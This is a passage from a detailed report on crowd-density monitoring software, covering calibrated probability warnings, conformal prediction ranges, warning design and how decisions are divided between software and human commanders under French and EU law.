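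The extra time makes the method a poor choice for use with every alert during a rush. It could be more useful before a disruptive measure, when a wrong decision would do more harm than a delay of a few seconds. It may also suit some people better than others. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked at the half of participants who followed wrong advice most often. On hard puzzles under time pressure, these participants got 70% right when they answered before seeing the recommendation and 55% when they saw it first.

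People may also keep rushing after the time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop's team switched timers on and off, and people who had worked under pressure continued to work quickly after the timers disappeared. An operator who has spent an hour clearing alerts quickly might do the same even when there is time to look properly.

### Training with deliberate errors

Telling people that software makes mistakes is not enough. The face-matching volunteers knew that their system was right 92.3% of the time, and many still gave up correct answers when it was wrong. Training could instead let operators experience the mistakes, by having them watch recorded video in which some alerts are wrong and others are missing, and then showing them what they overlooked.

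None of the experiments above tested such training, so the case for it is indirect. The mammography experiment did roughly the opposite, giving participants a run of correct suggestions before the first error. A new operator who practises only on a vendor's best examples gets a similar introduction.

The French courses were short. RATP staff had about an hour on the software, and Paris police operators had a two-hour module on settings and event logs. SNCF staff had three two-hour modules, covering use of the software, data protection and computer security, and ethics. In Cannes, the company gave a full day's training at each event. In its descriptions of these courses, the committee mentions no practice in recognising the software's errors.

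If most alerts in training are false, operators may learn to dismiss alerts. An operator who rejects nine of ten wrong alerts but also five of ten correct ones has mostly learned to distrust the software. If false alerts are the only errors in the exercises, operators won't learn to check for dangers the software has missed, which is the harder habit to acquire because normal work almost never rewards it. Some exercises should therefore show a dangerous situation with no alert, and others a correct alert after a long run of false ones.

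## What a calibrated warning should say

Even a well-trained operator who sees "5.2 people per square metre" can't tell whether the true density might be 4 or 7. Stating the uncertainty in the warning helps only if the stated uncertainty is right.

### Density now, density soon and the chance of injury

A commander wants to know how dense the crowd is, how dense it will be in a few minutes, and how likely it is that someone will get hurt. Existing data can support tested statements about current density and density a few minutes ahead, but hardly any about the likelihood of injury.

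Staff can check estimates of current density by counting the people in a few hundred pictures by hand. A five-minute forecast can be compared with what happens five minutes later, so one camera provides 12 such tests an hour. Closing a gate invalidates the test, because the forecast is for what happens if nobody intervenes.

Injuries are far too rare to show whether a stated chance of injury is accurate. Even the drone tests by AllGhayth and colleagues had only two danger episodes. Suppose software gives a 1% chance of injury. To be 95% confident that the true figure is no higher, a city would need about 300 similar situations in a row without an injury. At 40 situations a year, that would take more than seven years. Staff would also have intervened in many of them, so nobody would know what would have happened otherwise.

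Weather forecasters can do better with rare dangers because they have more cases and can't prevent the event. The US Storm Prediction Center has given probabilities in its tornado watches since 2006, and *Tornado Watch Probabilities in Practice* (Dunham, Krocak and Prestley, 2025) found that these probabilities perform very well.

Crowd software should therefore give the chance that density will pass a limit, and leave out any percentage for injuries.

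### What "below 6" hides

Suppose that when the software reports 5.2 people per square metre, the true density follows a bell curve around 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A density of 6 is one standard deviation above the estimate, so there is a 16% chance that the true density is already above 6. A display with a single threshold at 6 would still show "below 6", just as it would for an almost empty passage.

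For the same reading, the chance of more than 6 would be about 0.4% with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 31% with a standard deviation of 1.6. A consistent error also changes the chance, which rises from 16% to 35% if the software reads 0.5 too low in packed crowds.

### Checking the percentages

*Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on heavy rain, points out that a single forecast of 16% can't be right or wrong. Judging the software takes many forecasts.

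A reliability diagram compares stated chances with what happened. An analyst groups the forecasts by stated chance, works out how often the event occurred in each group and plots one against the other. These invented figures are for forecasts that a passage will be above 6 people per square metre in five minutes:

| Stated chance | Forecasts | Times above 6 | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 22 | 5.5% |
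| 30% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

For well-calibrated software, the points lie close to the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. Here the 5% forecasts are fine, but the 30% forecasts understate the danger. The 80% forecasts in the last row look too high, but ten forecasts are too few to tell. Even if the true chance were 80%, six or fewer events would occur about one time in eight.

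Most stated chances will be close to zero, so few forecasts will give high ones. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) handles this by merging neighbouring groups of forecasts, with no group spanning more than 10 percentage points. It plots each group at its average stated chance because the midpoint could be misleading.

The Brier score sums up the errors in one number, and lower is better:

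Brier score = average of (stated chance − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose 20 of 100 situations become dangerous. Software that gives 20% every time scores 0.16. It is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones. A second program gives 90% in 20 situations, of which 14 become dangerous, and 5% in the other 80, of which six do. It scores better, at 0.106, even though only 70% of the situations it rated at 90% became dangerous.

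A good score can therefore hide poor calibration, so *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) checked calibration separately. By its standard, forecasts should be as sharp, or informative, as possible while remaining calibrated.

When events are rare, the score looks better than it should. In the earlier example with 18 dangerous checks out of 180,000, software that always gave a 0% chance would score 0.0001. Analysts should compare the score with the one a trivial forecast like this would get, and look separately at the cases where the stated chance was high.

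*EVEREST* (2026), which forecasts solar flares, shows why a small average calibration error isn't enough. For its rarest events, stated and observed frequencies differed by only 1.6 percentage points on average. The paper also looked for the alarm threshold with the lowest total loss, counting a missed event as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With perfectly calibrated probabilities, acting above 1/21, or about 5%, would minimize expected loss, but the best threshold in the test was 24%. Few forecasts may have fallen between 5% and 24%, or the stated probabilities in that range may have been too high. A commander would need to know which, because many decisions about crowds involve probabilities in that range.

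### Conformal prediction, step by step

The bell curve above was an assumption. Conformal prediction builds a range from past errors without assuming any particular curve. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, explain the method. For an 80% range, it could work like this:

1. Staff set aside 99 pictures that the program never trained on and count the people by hand.
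2. They note how far off the program's density was in each picture, ignoring whether it was too high or too low.
3. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 80th. Say it is 1.0.
4. For a new reading of 5.2, the software gives a range of 5.2 ± 1.0, or 4.2 to 6.2.

The new picture also has an error, which makes 100 in total. If the new picture is the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to be in any of the 100 places when the errors are sorted by size. In 80 of those places, it is no larger than 1.0, so the range contains the true density at least 80% of the time.

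The condition, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new cases makes no statistical difference. Crowd data violate it because a packed minute usually follows another packed minute. Stocker and colleagues show that this does little harm if conditions are stable and the influence of the past fades quickly. An abrupt change is much worse. Their example is a website whose traffic triples after a video goes viral, so that past forecast errors no longer represent the new ones. A downpour that sends everyone under one roof could have the same effect on a crowd forecast.

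The 80% is also an average. Suppose 95% of the pictures show sparse crowds and 5% show packed ones, and the range is right for 82% of the sparse pictures and 42% of the packed ones. The average is then 80%, but on a night when half the pictures show packed crowds, it falls to 62%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this failure, in which hard cases become more common than they were in the calibration data.

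A warning should give a wider range where the crowd is harder to count. *Crowd Counting with Decomposed Uncertainty* (2019) tested a program that estimates its own uncertainty and found that it generally estimated more uncertainty in dense parts of a picture. That is the right pattern, but an organiser would still have to check whether the ranges are wide enough in those parts.

### What newer methods can and can't repair

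Several methods adjust the forecast range as conditions change. Some give more weight to past cases that resemble the present one, and others discard old errors. Adaptive conformal inference widens the range after a miss, when the outcome falls outside it, and narrows it slightly after a success. For an 80% range, a miss moves the setting that controls the width four times as far as a success does, so the adjustments cancel out when one forecast in five misses.

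This works over the long run, but a crush may develop within minutes. A five-minute forecast can't be checked until five minutes have passed, and by then a passage may already be full. The method also needs the true outcome, but during an event the software usually has only its own later reading. It can therefore correct its forecasts, but not the error from a camera that undercounts all evening.

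*Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) adapts faster by keeping a separate setting for each state it recognises. A stadium might have one for arrivals and another for the final whistle. The method is faster only if it predicts the switch correctly and has enough data from the new state. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) adjusts the weights using a few samples from the new environment, without needing the true answers. That could help with a new camera, before anyone has counted the people in its pictures.

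None of this protects against a change that nobody anticipated. The software has to set the range before the outcome is known, so a sudden shift can make the outcome almost certain to fall outside it, as *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) explains.

Li and colleagues tested 80% ranges at the SAIL festival in Amsterdam. The ranges came from a different method, but they give an idea of how large the problem is. For the next 90 seconds, the best version's ranges contained the true count 77 to 83% of the time, depending on the sensor and direction. On the last day, one sensor that had usually peaked at about 40 people recorded up to 148 during a two-hour period. In that period, the best version's ranges contained the true count 74% of the time, and the worst version's 60%.

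A drop to 74% is mild, and with only 80 forecasts it could be chance. But the ranges did much worse over a whole hour. With the best version, every count stayed within the range in only 39 to 69% of forecasts, depending on the sensor. Even if a range has an 80% chance of containing the count at each moment, it can be much less likely to contain every count over the next hour.

### Do people decide better with numbers?

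The best evidence comes from weather warnings. In a 2022 paper, *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues had 489 students decide whether to shelter from 40 simulated storms, with seven forecast updates for each. Different groups saw a percentage, a range of percentages, a colour, a colour with a range, or the official terms "watch" and "warning".

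Percentages led to the best understanding, decisions and trust, even though the researchers gave the other formats an advantage by matching their categories to the best decisions. Orange, for example, appeared exactly when sheltering was the best choice. Yet when the true chance was 25 to 40%, people who saw only the colour overestimated it by 42 percentage points on average. Across all storms, adding a range to the colour cut the overestimate from 22 points to 15. Ranges alone helped people understand the chance about as well as single percentages did.

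Colour also led people to confuse likelihood with severity. The students knew that all the storms had equally strong winds, but those who saw only colours varied their damage ratings the most. A control room operator could make the same mistake by reading amber as "moderately dangerous" when the developer meant "probably above 5".

How much percentages help depends on the warning they replace. In *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, Qin, Joslyn and colleagues (2024) compared percentages with a plain outline of the warned area. When the outline marked a 10% chance of a tornado, percentages didn't change the overall quality of decisions. When it marked about 30%, people who saw percentages made better decisions. In interviews, people who had experienced tornadoes said they wouldn't shelter at 10% but would look for more information, which is equivalent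 to checking a camera in crowd safety.

Giving percentages may also reduce the effect of false alarms. In an experiment on salting icy roads, adding the chance of freezing improved decisions more than reducing false alarms did, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

These were mostly decisions by students or members of the public, without a control room's time pressure. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020) tested conditions closer to a control room's. It asked 34 people to choose helicopter landing sites on maps, half of them with a 25-second limit. Marking where the slope data were uncertain didn't change accuracy, which was about 89% overall, but it made people more likely to choose a flatter site farther from the casualty, with or without the limit. Showing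 uncertainty can thus make people more cautious without making them more accurate, and in a crowd, caution may mean an unnecessary closure. The time limit may not have put people under much pressure, because it didn't raise their reported stress.

Showing a forecast's uncertainty can also make experts less confident, as it did for the people who plan nurses' shifts in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026). But their confidence wasn't significantly related to how well they did, so a drop in confidence isn't necessarily a reason to hide the uncertainty.

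### The case for a plain colour

An operator can find one red tile on a wall of 50 much faster than one high percentage. The helicopter paper cites an experiment in which people had to decide whether to evacuate from a wildfire. Under time pressure, they judged most accurately when different colours showed the uncertainty, and less accurately when text did.

More detailed warnings can also hurt performance when the software is already accurate. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave people nine seconds to search each bag for weapons, with either a two-level or a four-level alarm. When the software was right 90% of the time, people did better with two levels. With four levels, they were worse than the software alone at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. At 70% and 80% accuracy, the difference between the two alarms wasn't significant. Each group had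 only six people, so this is a reason to test extra levels before adding them.

According to the University of Leeds' *Using categories to communicate risk information* (2026), people in the UK reliably take red weather warnings seriously, but a notable minority mix up amber and yellow. The middle levels of the five-level display by Roy Choudhury and colleagues are yellow for "elevated", amber for "advisory" and orange for "warning", so a hurried operator would have to remember the difference between three similar colours.

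A colour also hides how close a case was to the boundary between colours. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, had 104 people choose replies to customers' emails, with the AI's confidence shown as either a number or a traffic light. The AI ranked the wrong reply first for two of the emails. In one, the correct reply had a red light, and people shown numbers did better. In the other, both leading replies had a yellow light, which correctly suggested that the choice was open, and people shown lights did better. The difference probably came from where the developer had set the threshold between yellow and red.

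A sensible compromise is to use colour to show operators where to look first, then show the numbers when they open the alert. Each colour should correspond to one action, such as "look" or "call the commander".

### A model warning

This invented warning is for the 6 square metres nearest the gate in the earlier covered passage:

> 20:10. Exit passage, last 6 m² before the gate
>
> Density 5.2 per m² (80% range 4.2 to 6.2), up 0.5 in 5 minutes
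>
> Chance of more than 6 if nobody acts: 15% now, 60% by 20:20
>
> Camera live and in position. Light rain, range tested in rain
>
> Check: can people at the gate still turn round? Ask steward, channel 4
>
> To hold the entrance in time, decide by 20:15

The warning gives the place first because an average for the whole passage could hide the crowding at the gate. An operator also needs the place first when radioing a steward.

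The operator can see from the estimate and its range that the limit may already have been passed, and can use the trend to distinguish a passage that is filling from one that is emptying at the same density.

The 60% comes from the trend. If the density keeps rising by 0.1 a minute, it will be about 6.2 at 20:20. If the rate has a standard deviation of 0.05 a minute, the resulting standard deviation in density after ten minutes is 0.5. Combined with the present standard deviation of 0.8, this gives √(0.8² + 0.5²) = 0.94, and the chance that the density exceeds 6 is 58%. The display rounds this to 60% because a few hundred cases are too few to show that 58% is more accurate.

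If density rises steadily, the chance that it is above 6 at 20:20 is the same as the chance that it has passed 6 by then. If density goes up and down, the chance that it has passed 6 at some point is larger. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) explains that in that case the software needs many simulated paths to count how many cross the limit at any point. A program that forecasts only a single density can't provide a calibrated chance.

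The line about the camera helps the operator judge how much weight to give the rest of the warning. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, people made more cautious decisions when the forecast was more spread out, and also when they learned that forecasters were less sure. "Range tested in rain" matters because a range calibrated on dry evenings may be too narrow in rain.

The check lets the operator quickly find out whether the software is wrong. If people are strolling through the gate, the software has probably miscounted. If they can't turn round, the commander needn't wait for a better estimate.

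The deadline lets a commander use the forecast. The density is likely to reach 6 at about 20:18. With the response times used earlier, an order needs three minutes to take effect, so the commander has to decide by 20:15. Checking the picture and reaching the commander take another three minutes, which leaves two to decide.

Even so, waiting until 20:15, the latest time, is risky because there is an even chance that the density will have passed 6 by 20:18. A site that wanted the closure to take effect while that chance was still 25% would have had to decide at about 20:09, before this warning arrived. Such a site should set the software to warn at a lower density.

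An overconfident version of the same warning might look like this:

> Crush risk 94% in Zone B. Evacuate immediately.

No data supports the 94%, and an evacuation could send people towards the packed gate. The wording gives the operator nothing to check and the commander no reason to consider the milder step of holding the entrance.

A vague version fails differently:

> Elevated crowd activity in Zone B. Please monitor.

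This warning would be true all evening at most festivals, so no outcome could prove it wrong. It could also leave a commander waiting for a clearer message until 20:15 had passed.

A calibrated warning such as "15% now" may sound too reassuring. The University of Leeds briefing notes that describing an event as unlikely can reduce both concern and trust in the forecast, and recommends concrete instructions for unlikely but severe events. Here, the check and the deadline provide those instructions.

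### When the software can't see

The display needs a separate state for "no reading". Grey would suit it, because green suggests safety and amber suggests moderate danger. What else the display should show depends on what is missing:

| Situation | What to show |
|---|---|
| No usable picture | No density; the time and value of the last good reading |
| Part of the area hidden | Density for the visible part only, with the rest marked as unmeasured |
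| Conditions unlike any in the tests | The estimate, marked "untested", with no percentages |
| Entry or exit counts missing | Current density, but no forecast based on those counts |

The message for a lost picture could read:

> 20:10. NO READING: exit passage, last 6 m² before the gate
>
> No usable picture since 20:07 (water on lens)
>
> Last reading 4.9 per m² and rising. Density now unknown
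>
> Use camera 14 or ask steward, channel 4

The last reading is useful for only a few minutes. If density rises by 0.6 a minute, as it did in the filling space described earlier, 4.9 becomes 7.9 in five minutes. The display should show how old the reading is and remove it once it passes the age limit staff have set for that place.

Gaps recorded as zeros also distort averages. If the software averages density over two minutes and the picture fails for one of them, a true density of 6 appears as 3 and the passage seems to be emptying. The Amsterdam data stored missing counts as zeros, and Li and colleagues examined a two-hour period in which about 30% of the data were missing. One version of the Amazon model widened its ranges sharply when the gap began. The researchers prefer this to a narrow but wrong range, although telling the model which values are missing would be safer still.

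The same applies to averages across cameras. If three cameras report 2 people per square metre and a fourth, which covers the gate, has failed, the display shouldn't show 2 as the density of the whole site.

Software can't always detect when a picture is unusable. The drone program, for example, accepted blurred pictures. The display should therefore list the checks that the camera passed, such as a live picture and the correct position, instead of a general "camera OK". Operators also need a button that marks a picture as unusable and turns the reading grey on every screen, including the commander's.

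## Which decisions stay with the commander

Under the model warning, the commander has until 20:15 to decide whether to hold the entrance. If nobody decides by then, the software does nothing. A city could instead let the software play an announcement or even close the gate.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Example | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| The software informs | In the French trial, an alert directed the operator to a camera | Nothing happens |
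| The software recommends | A program proposes where to send firefighters during a wildfire | Nothing happens |
| The software acts unless stopped | Some fire alarms give staff a few minutes to investigate before the sirens sound | The measure goes ahead |
| The software acts and reports | Loudspeaker announcements near Gangnam Station in Seoul | The measure has already happened |

Software that only provides information can still have a lot of influence. The French railway SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators, according to the Comité d'évaluation, so the software largely determines what they look at. The South Korean smart-city website smartcity.go.kr (2024) describes monitoring that focuses only on footage in which software has detected an incident. Operators can reject an alert, but they can't easily correct the error when the software fails to show them relevant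 footage.

The wildfire program is an example from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). In crowd safety, the closest equivalent is a simulation that compares possible measures before staff choose one.

The Gangnam system goes furthest in automating the response. Seocho, a district of Seoul, launched it in October 2023 at two places along a 300-metre stretch that about 160,000 people pass through each day. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Seocho-gu Uses AI to Detect Crowds and Disperse Citizens*, the software measures density every second and shows the result to pedestrians on large boards, in green for up to 2 people per square metre, yellow for 3 to 4 and red for 5 or more. At red, loudspeakers on the camera poles also play announcements, apparently without anyone's approval, and the system contacts the city's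 disaster control room, the police and the fire service.

The district had first planned to start the announcements at 6 people per square metre, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI ... Rapid Detection of Theft and Violence to Prevent Crime*. In the earlier example of a filling space, starting at 5 instead would give people an extra 100 seconds.

Some automatic actions are less visible. Since 2023, Seoul's software has sent its alerts to several control rooms at once, according to The Star's *Seoul to adopt crowd alert to avoid repeat of Halloween tragedy* (2023). Drishti sends instructions straight to guards. The Asia Business Daily's *When Seoul Station Gets Crowded, Robots Rush In* describes a trial at the station in which software passes its crowd analysis to a robot that guides people to disperse. A robot that drives into a packed passage also takes up space there.

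### The case for letting the software act

An automatic closure would take effect three minutes sooner than in the six-minute response used earlier, because it skips the one minute spent checking the picture and the two spent reaching the commander. In the filling space, an alert meant to keep density below 5 people per square metre could then be set at 3.2 instead of 1.4.

People can also take much longer to decide than planned. At Astroworld, the decision took 38 minutes. Organisers lose money when they stop a show, and officials may fear blame for a needless closure. These pressures are weaker if they agree on a threshold for stopping weeks earlier.

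Itaewon provides the strongest argument. People at the top of the alley didn't know that others had fallen below. A loudspeaker there could have broadcast a request to stop as soon as density passed a limit, and the message wouldn't have depended on the police answering the calls.

### The case for a human decision

Most measures move people somewhere else, and the software may not be measuring conditions there. People can also overlook where the crowd will go. The match commander at Hillsborough later said he hadn't considered that supporters coming through Gate C might go down the tunnel to the central pens. But a commander can ask officers inside how full the pens are, whereas a program that measured only the crush outside would have had no data against opening the gate.

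False alarms are another problem. In the example with 300 cameras, closing a gate at every alert would cause about 18 needless closures an hour, and a queue would build up outside each time. A steward at the gate can often tell within seconds that the software has made a mistake.

Accountability is another reason to leave decisions with the commander. After a disaster, an inquiry can ask a commander what they knew and why they gave an order. It can also question whoever approved an automatic threshold, but that person may have done so months earlier, knowing nothing about the conditions that night.

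This last argument, about responsibility, is weaker than it seems. At the public hearing on Itaewon, each level of the police blamed another, although people had made all the decisions. A written rule with a named author might have made responsibility clearer. The better reason to keep a commander in charge of a gate is that a person can find out what is happening on both sides of it.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

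The two sides disagree most about measures that are hard to undo and urgently needed. The earlier cost formula can help here, with one change. The benefit of automatic action is only the loss that it prevents by being faster than a person. Call this D. If C is again the cost of acting needlessly and p is the probability of danger, automatic action is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C/(C + D)

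This assumes that the person would recognise every false alarm and act on every real danger. As before, suppose that timely action avoids a loss of 99. If each minute of delay forfeits 11 of that, a three-minute wait for a human decision gives a D of 33. With invented costs, the thresholds are:

| Step | Cost if needless | Automatic action worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Share the alert with other control rooms | 0.5 | 1.5% |
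| Play a fixed announcement | 2 | 6% |
| Send a steward to look | 5 | 13% |
| Close a gate | 33 | 50% |
| Stop the show | 99 | 75% |

A 9% chance that an alert is correct, as in the 300-camera example, would justify sharing the alert and playing the announcement automatically, but none of the actions further down the table.

Commanders don't act on every real danger. If they missed half of them, waiting for them would do more harm, and the threshold for closing a gate automatically would fall from 50% to 33%. If they never acted, it would fall to 25%, the same as in the earlier calculation without a human alternative. So under these assumptions, closing gates automatically on alerts that are right 9% of the time wouldn't be justified even if commanders never acted.

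Very precise density alerts don't settle the matter either, because p is the chance of danger, not the chance that the density reading is right. Almost all of RATP's correct density alerts at the Olympics needed no action.

The harm from a mistake also depends on the site. If a second camera shows plenty of room outside the gate, the harm from a needless closure might be 5 instead of 33, and the threshold for closing the gate automatically would be 13%. An organiser could reasonably treat that gate differently from one that opens onto a busy road.

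### What to authorise in advance

A sensible default is to let the software take quick steps that do little harm and are easy to reverse. It can send an alert to an agreed list of control rooms, bring the nearest camera up on the operator's screen and show on public boards that a street is crowded. The commander should decide on closures, one-way routes, train stops, evacuations and stopping an event.

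Announcements are a borderline case, because staff can't take back a message once people have acted on it. Their usefulness and risk depend heavily on the wording. The Asia Business Daily's *Songpa-gu to Establish 'Multi-Crowd Fusion and Analysis Platform' Within the Year* describes a planned announcement that says the area is congested and asks people nearby "to move carefully". This would probably do no harm, but it gives people stuck in a crowd nothing useful to do. Telling them to leave by the east exit would be more useful, but much more dangerous if that exit was blocked.

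The software could therefore be allowed to play one fixed message at the approaches, asking people to wait or take another street. Anything that directs people already inside the crowd should need an operator's approval. Seoul's Seongdong district has placed its boards at the entrances to Seongsu Station and to nearby alleys, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seongdong-gu Introduces Smart Crowd Management System for Year-End and New Year Period*. People there can still choose another route.

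Even a harmless message loses its effect if it plays all evening. That is a reason to count automatic announcements as well as alerts, and to raise the threshold or change the wording if pedestrians stop reacting.

Commanders can also delegate authority in advance. For example, the supervisor at an entrance could be allowed to hold the crowd for up to three minutes as soon as an operator confirms that the passage inside is too full. Full automation would save three minutes, and this saves two of them because nobody has to reach the commander first. The operator still checks the picture, and the supervisor can still see the queue. For most gates, this is probably better than automatic closure.

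The "acts unless stopped" approach works badly when many alerts arrive at once. If ten arrive together, each takes a minute to check and each has a 30-second countdown, at least nine countdowns will run out before the operator reaches them. The software would therefore act unsupervised most often when operators are busiest. It is safer to limit countdowns to steps the software would be allowed to take without one.

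### Four hard cases

Deference means that the software leaves a decision to the commander and follows it, while still reporting what it measures. The rules below are a proposal, based on the failures described earlier, for cases where deference is harder because the commander does not answer quickly or turns out to be wrong.

| Situation | What the software repeats | Whom it contacts next | What it must not do | What it records |
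|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | Place, latest density and time left to decide | A second operator, then a deputy with the commander's authority | Treat silence as approval | When the alert appeared on each screen and who opened it |
| The commander rejects an alert and density keeps rising | The alert, when density reaches the next agreed level | The safety officer, at a level the commander agreed to beforehand | Exaggerate the risk or look for a commander who will say yes | The reason for the rejection, and density before and after it |
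| Two commanders disagree | The same figures to both, for both sides of the gate | The person named beforehand to settle disputes | Choose a side or carry out whichever order came last | Both orders, their times and the final decision |
| Lost communications | The last reading and its age, over a backup channel | The supervisor on site who has fallback authority | Give itself new powers or show old readings as live | When the connection failed and returned, with the readings in between |

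For example, the warning about the exit passage arrives at 20:10. If the operator hasn't opened the warning by 20:11, it appears on a second operator's screen, and at 20:12 it goes to the deputy, who has three minutes before the deadline. The deputy must have the authority to hold the entrance, since escalating the warning is useless if the deputy can't act on it. If nobody has decided by 20:15, the software should update the forecast. An order at 20:16 would take effect at 20:19, when density would be about 6.1.

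The second case is harder, because the commander may have information that the software lacks. Suppose the commander rejects the warning at 20:11 because a steward reports that people are leaving steadily. Repeating the warning every 30 seconds would only encourage the commander to mute it. But if density reaches 6 at 20:18, the warning should sound again, because that is new information.

Sending a safety officer an alert that the commander rejected is consistent with deferring to the commander only if everyone agreed to this before the event. Otherwise the software would be bypassing the commander. The safety officer can call the commander, but can overrule the decision only if the event plan allows it.

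The commander should also be able to give a reason with one tap, such as "reading is wrong", "already acting" or "waiting". If the log also showed the crowd density after each alert was closed, false entries like those at Itaewon would be easier to spot.

Disagreements often have a sensible cause. The organiser may want to close an entrance because the passage inside is filling, while the police want it open because the queue is spilling into traffic. Both need to see the crowd density in the passage and in the queue. They could agree in advance on a temporary measure, such as letting people in at half the usual rate for two minutes while they talk. The commander responsible for the entrance would give the order.

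At the Love Parade, the police contact officer had no working radio or mobile phone. A backup channel therefore shouldn't depend on the same network or person as the main one. If a public board loses its connection, it should go blank, because people would take a green board to mean that the street ahead was clear.

People could die while the software waits for someone who never answers, and this is the strongest objection to these rules. If a site can't make sure that someone with authority will be available within a few minutes, the organiser should admit fewer people from the start, so that the crowd stays safe without a quick decision. An automatic gate would be a poor remedy, because nobody would be there to deal with the queue outside.

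### Software that learns when to ask a person

Researchers have developed methods, known as learning to defer, that train software to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. The simplest version passes on any case in which the software's confidence is below a set level. More advanced versions also learn from people's past answers, so they can take into account where people tend to do better. In outline, the software passes on a case when

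expected cost of the person's errors + cost of asking < expected cost of the software's errors

Suppose half of the pictures are clear and half are dark. The software correctly classifies whether a crowd is too dense in 98% of the clear pictures and 70% of the dark ones. An operator is right on 95% of the clear pictures and 90% of the dark ones. The software alone averages 84% and the operator alone 92.5%. If the software handles the clear pictures and sends the dark ones to the operator, together they get 94% right.

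Passing cases to the operator helps only if the operator has time and is more accurate than the software on those cases. If a rushed operator is right on only 65% of the dark pictures, average accuracy would fall to 81.5%, below the 84% that the software achieves alone.

Difficult cases also tend to arrive together. If a storm makes 40 cameras unreliable at once, the software may send all 40 pictures to the operator, who would reach the last one after 39 minutes at a minute each. When deciding whether to ask the operator, the software should count the delay from every case already waiting instead of assuming a fixed delay. It should send the most urgent cases first.

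Training the software is also difficult because it requires records of how operators judged dangerous crowds, and very few exist. Records from quiet evenings would only show how accurate operators are when they have plenty of time.

Despite their name, these methods give the software some authority, because it decides when a person gets to decide. That is reasonable for questions such as whose count to use when a picture is dark, but it would be a mistake to let the software decide whether to ask the commander about closing a gate. Under the rules above, the commander decides whether to close a gate, however confident the software is. When nobody has time to check a doubtful picture, the display should mark the reading as unreliable.

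### What French law requires

French law largely limits crowd software to informing people. Senators Dumont and de La Gontrie describe a principle of "human primacy" in the 2023 law. The software must always stay under its users' control, and they must be able to interrupt it at any time.

The 2026 extension, which runs until the end of 2030, keeps the software's role narrow. According to the version in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026), the software's only purpose is to detect predetermined events in real time and report them, so that the security services can take the necessary measures. This seems to rule out automatic gate closures, and probably automatic announcements like those near Gangnam Station. The older ban on basing decisions about individuals on an alert alone might not have covered gate closures, which affect a whole crowd.

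The principle protects people's control over the software, but a control room could ignore every alert and still comply with it. The organisations that use the software therefore have to set the rules about deputies and deadlines.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

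These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into certain regulated products.

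Whether crowd software counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. The most relevant entry on the list covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, send out emergency services such as the police, or decide which call gets help first. The European Commission's draft guidelines say that a system that forecasts where emergency services will be needed falls under this entry only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send them. Applied to crowds, the draft suggests the following:

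| What the software does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Measures density and alerts a control room | Probably not |
| Ranks emergency calls about a crowd by urgency | Yes |
| Recommends where to send police during a crush | Probably |
| Sends police automatically | Yes |
| Plays an announcement or closes a gate | Probably not under this entry |

The law enforcement entry probably doesn't change this. It mainly concerns systems that assess individuals, and the draft excludes software that detects unusual movements without identifying anyone. Software that recognised faces in the crowd would fall under separate, stricter rules.

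Adding a person to the process doesn't take a system off the list. In the wildfire example, people make the final decision, but the program is still high-risk because it gives clear recommendations on where to send staff. The draft applies the exemption for preparatory work to a program that interprets weather data before a likely emergency. Analysts and a commander then evaluate and confirm its output. Software that helps police plan their positions the day before a festival might also qualify, but software that gives live recommendations during a crush probably wouldn't.

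The Commission could still change this. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*.

If the draft stands, a program that recommends where to send police could be high-risk under the AI Act even if a commander makes every decision, while one that closes a gate by itself might not be. Outside France, an organiser who wants a person to decide whether to close the gate can't assume that the Act requires this, and should write the requirement into the event plan and the contract with the software company.

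## How to test the system and the people using it

Someone has to check that the software detects dangerous crowding, that staff do better with it than without it, and that it follows the event plan's rules, such as one that only a commander can close a gate. A city can't stage a crush to test this, and most venues will never have a real one, so every test has to use a substitute.

### What a perfect score proves

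Suppose software raises a timely alert in all 30 dangerous situations in a test. If its true miss rate were 10%, it would get 30 in a row right with a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A perfect score on 30 events therefore rules out miss rates above roughly 10%, at 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out 8%. In general, after n events without a miss:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3/n

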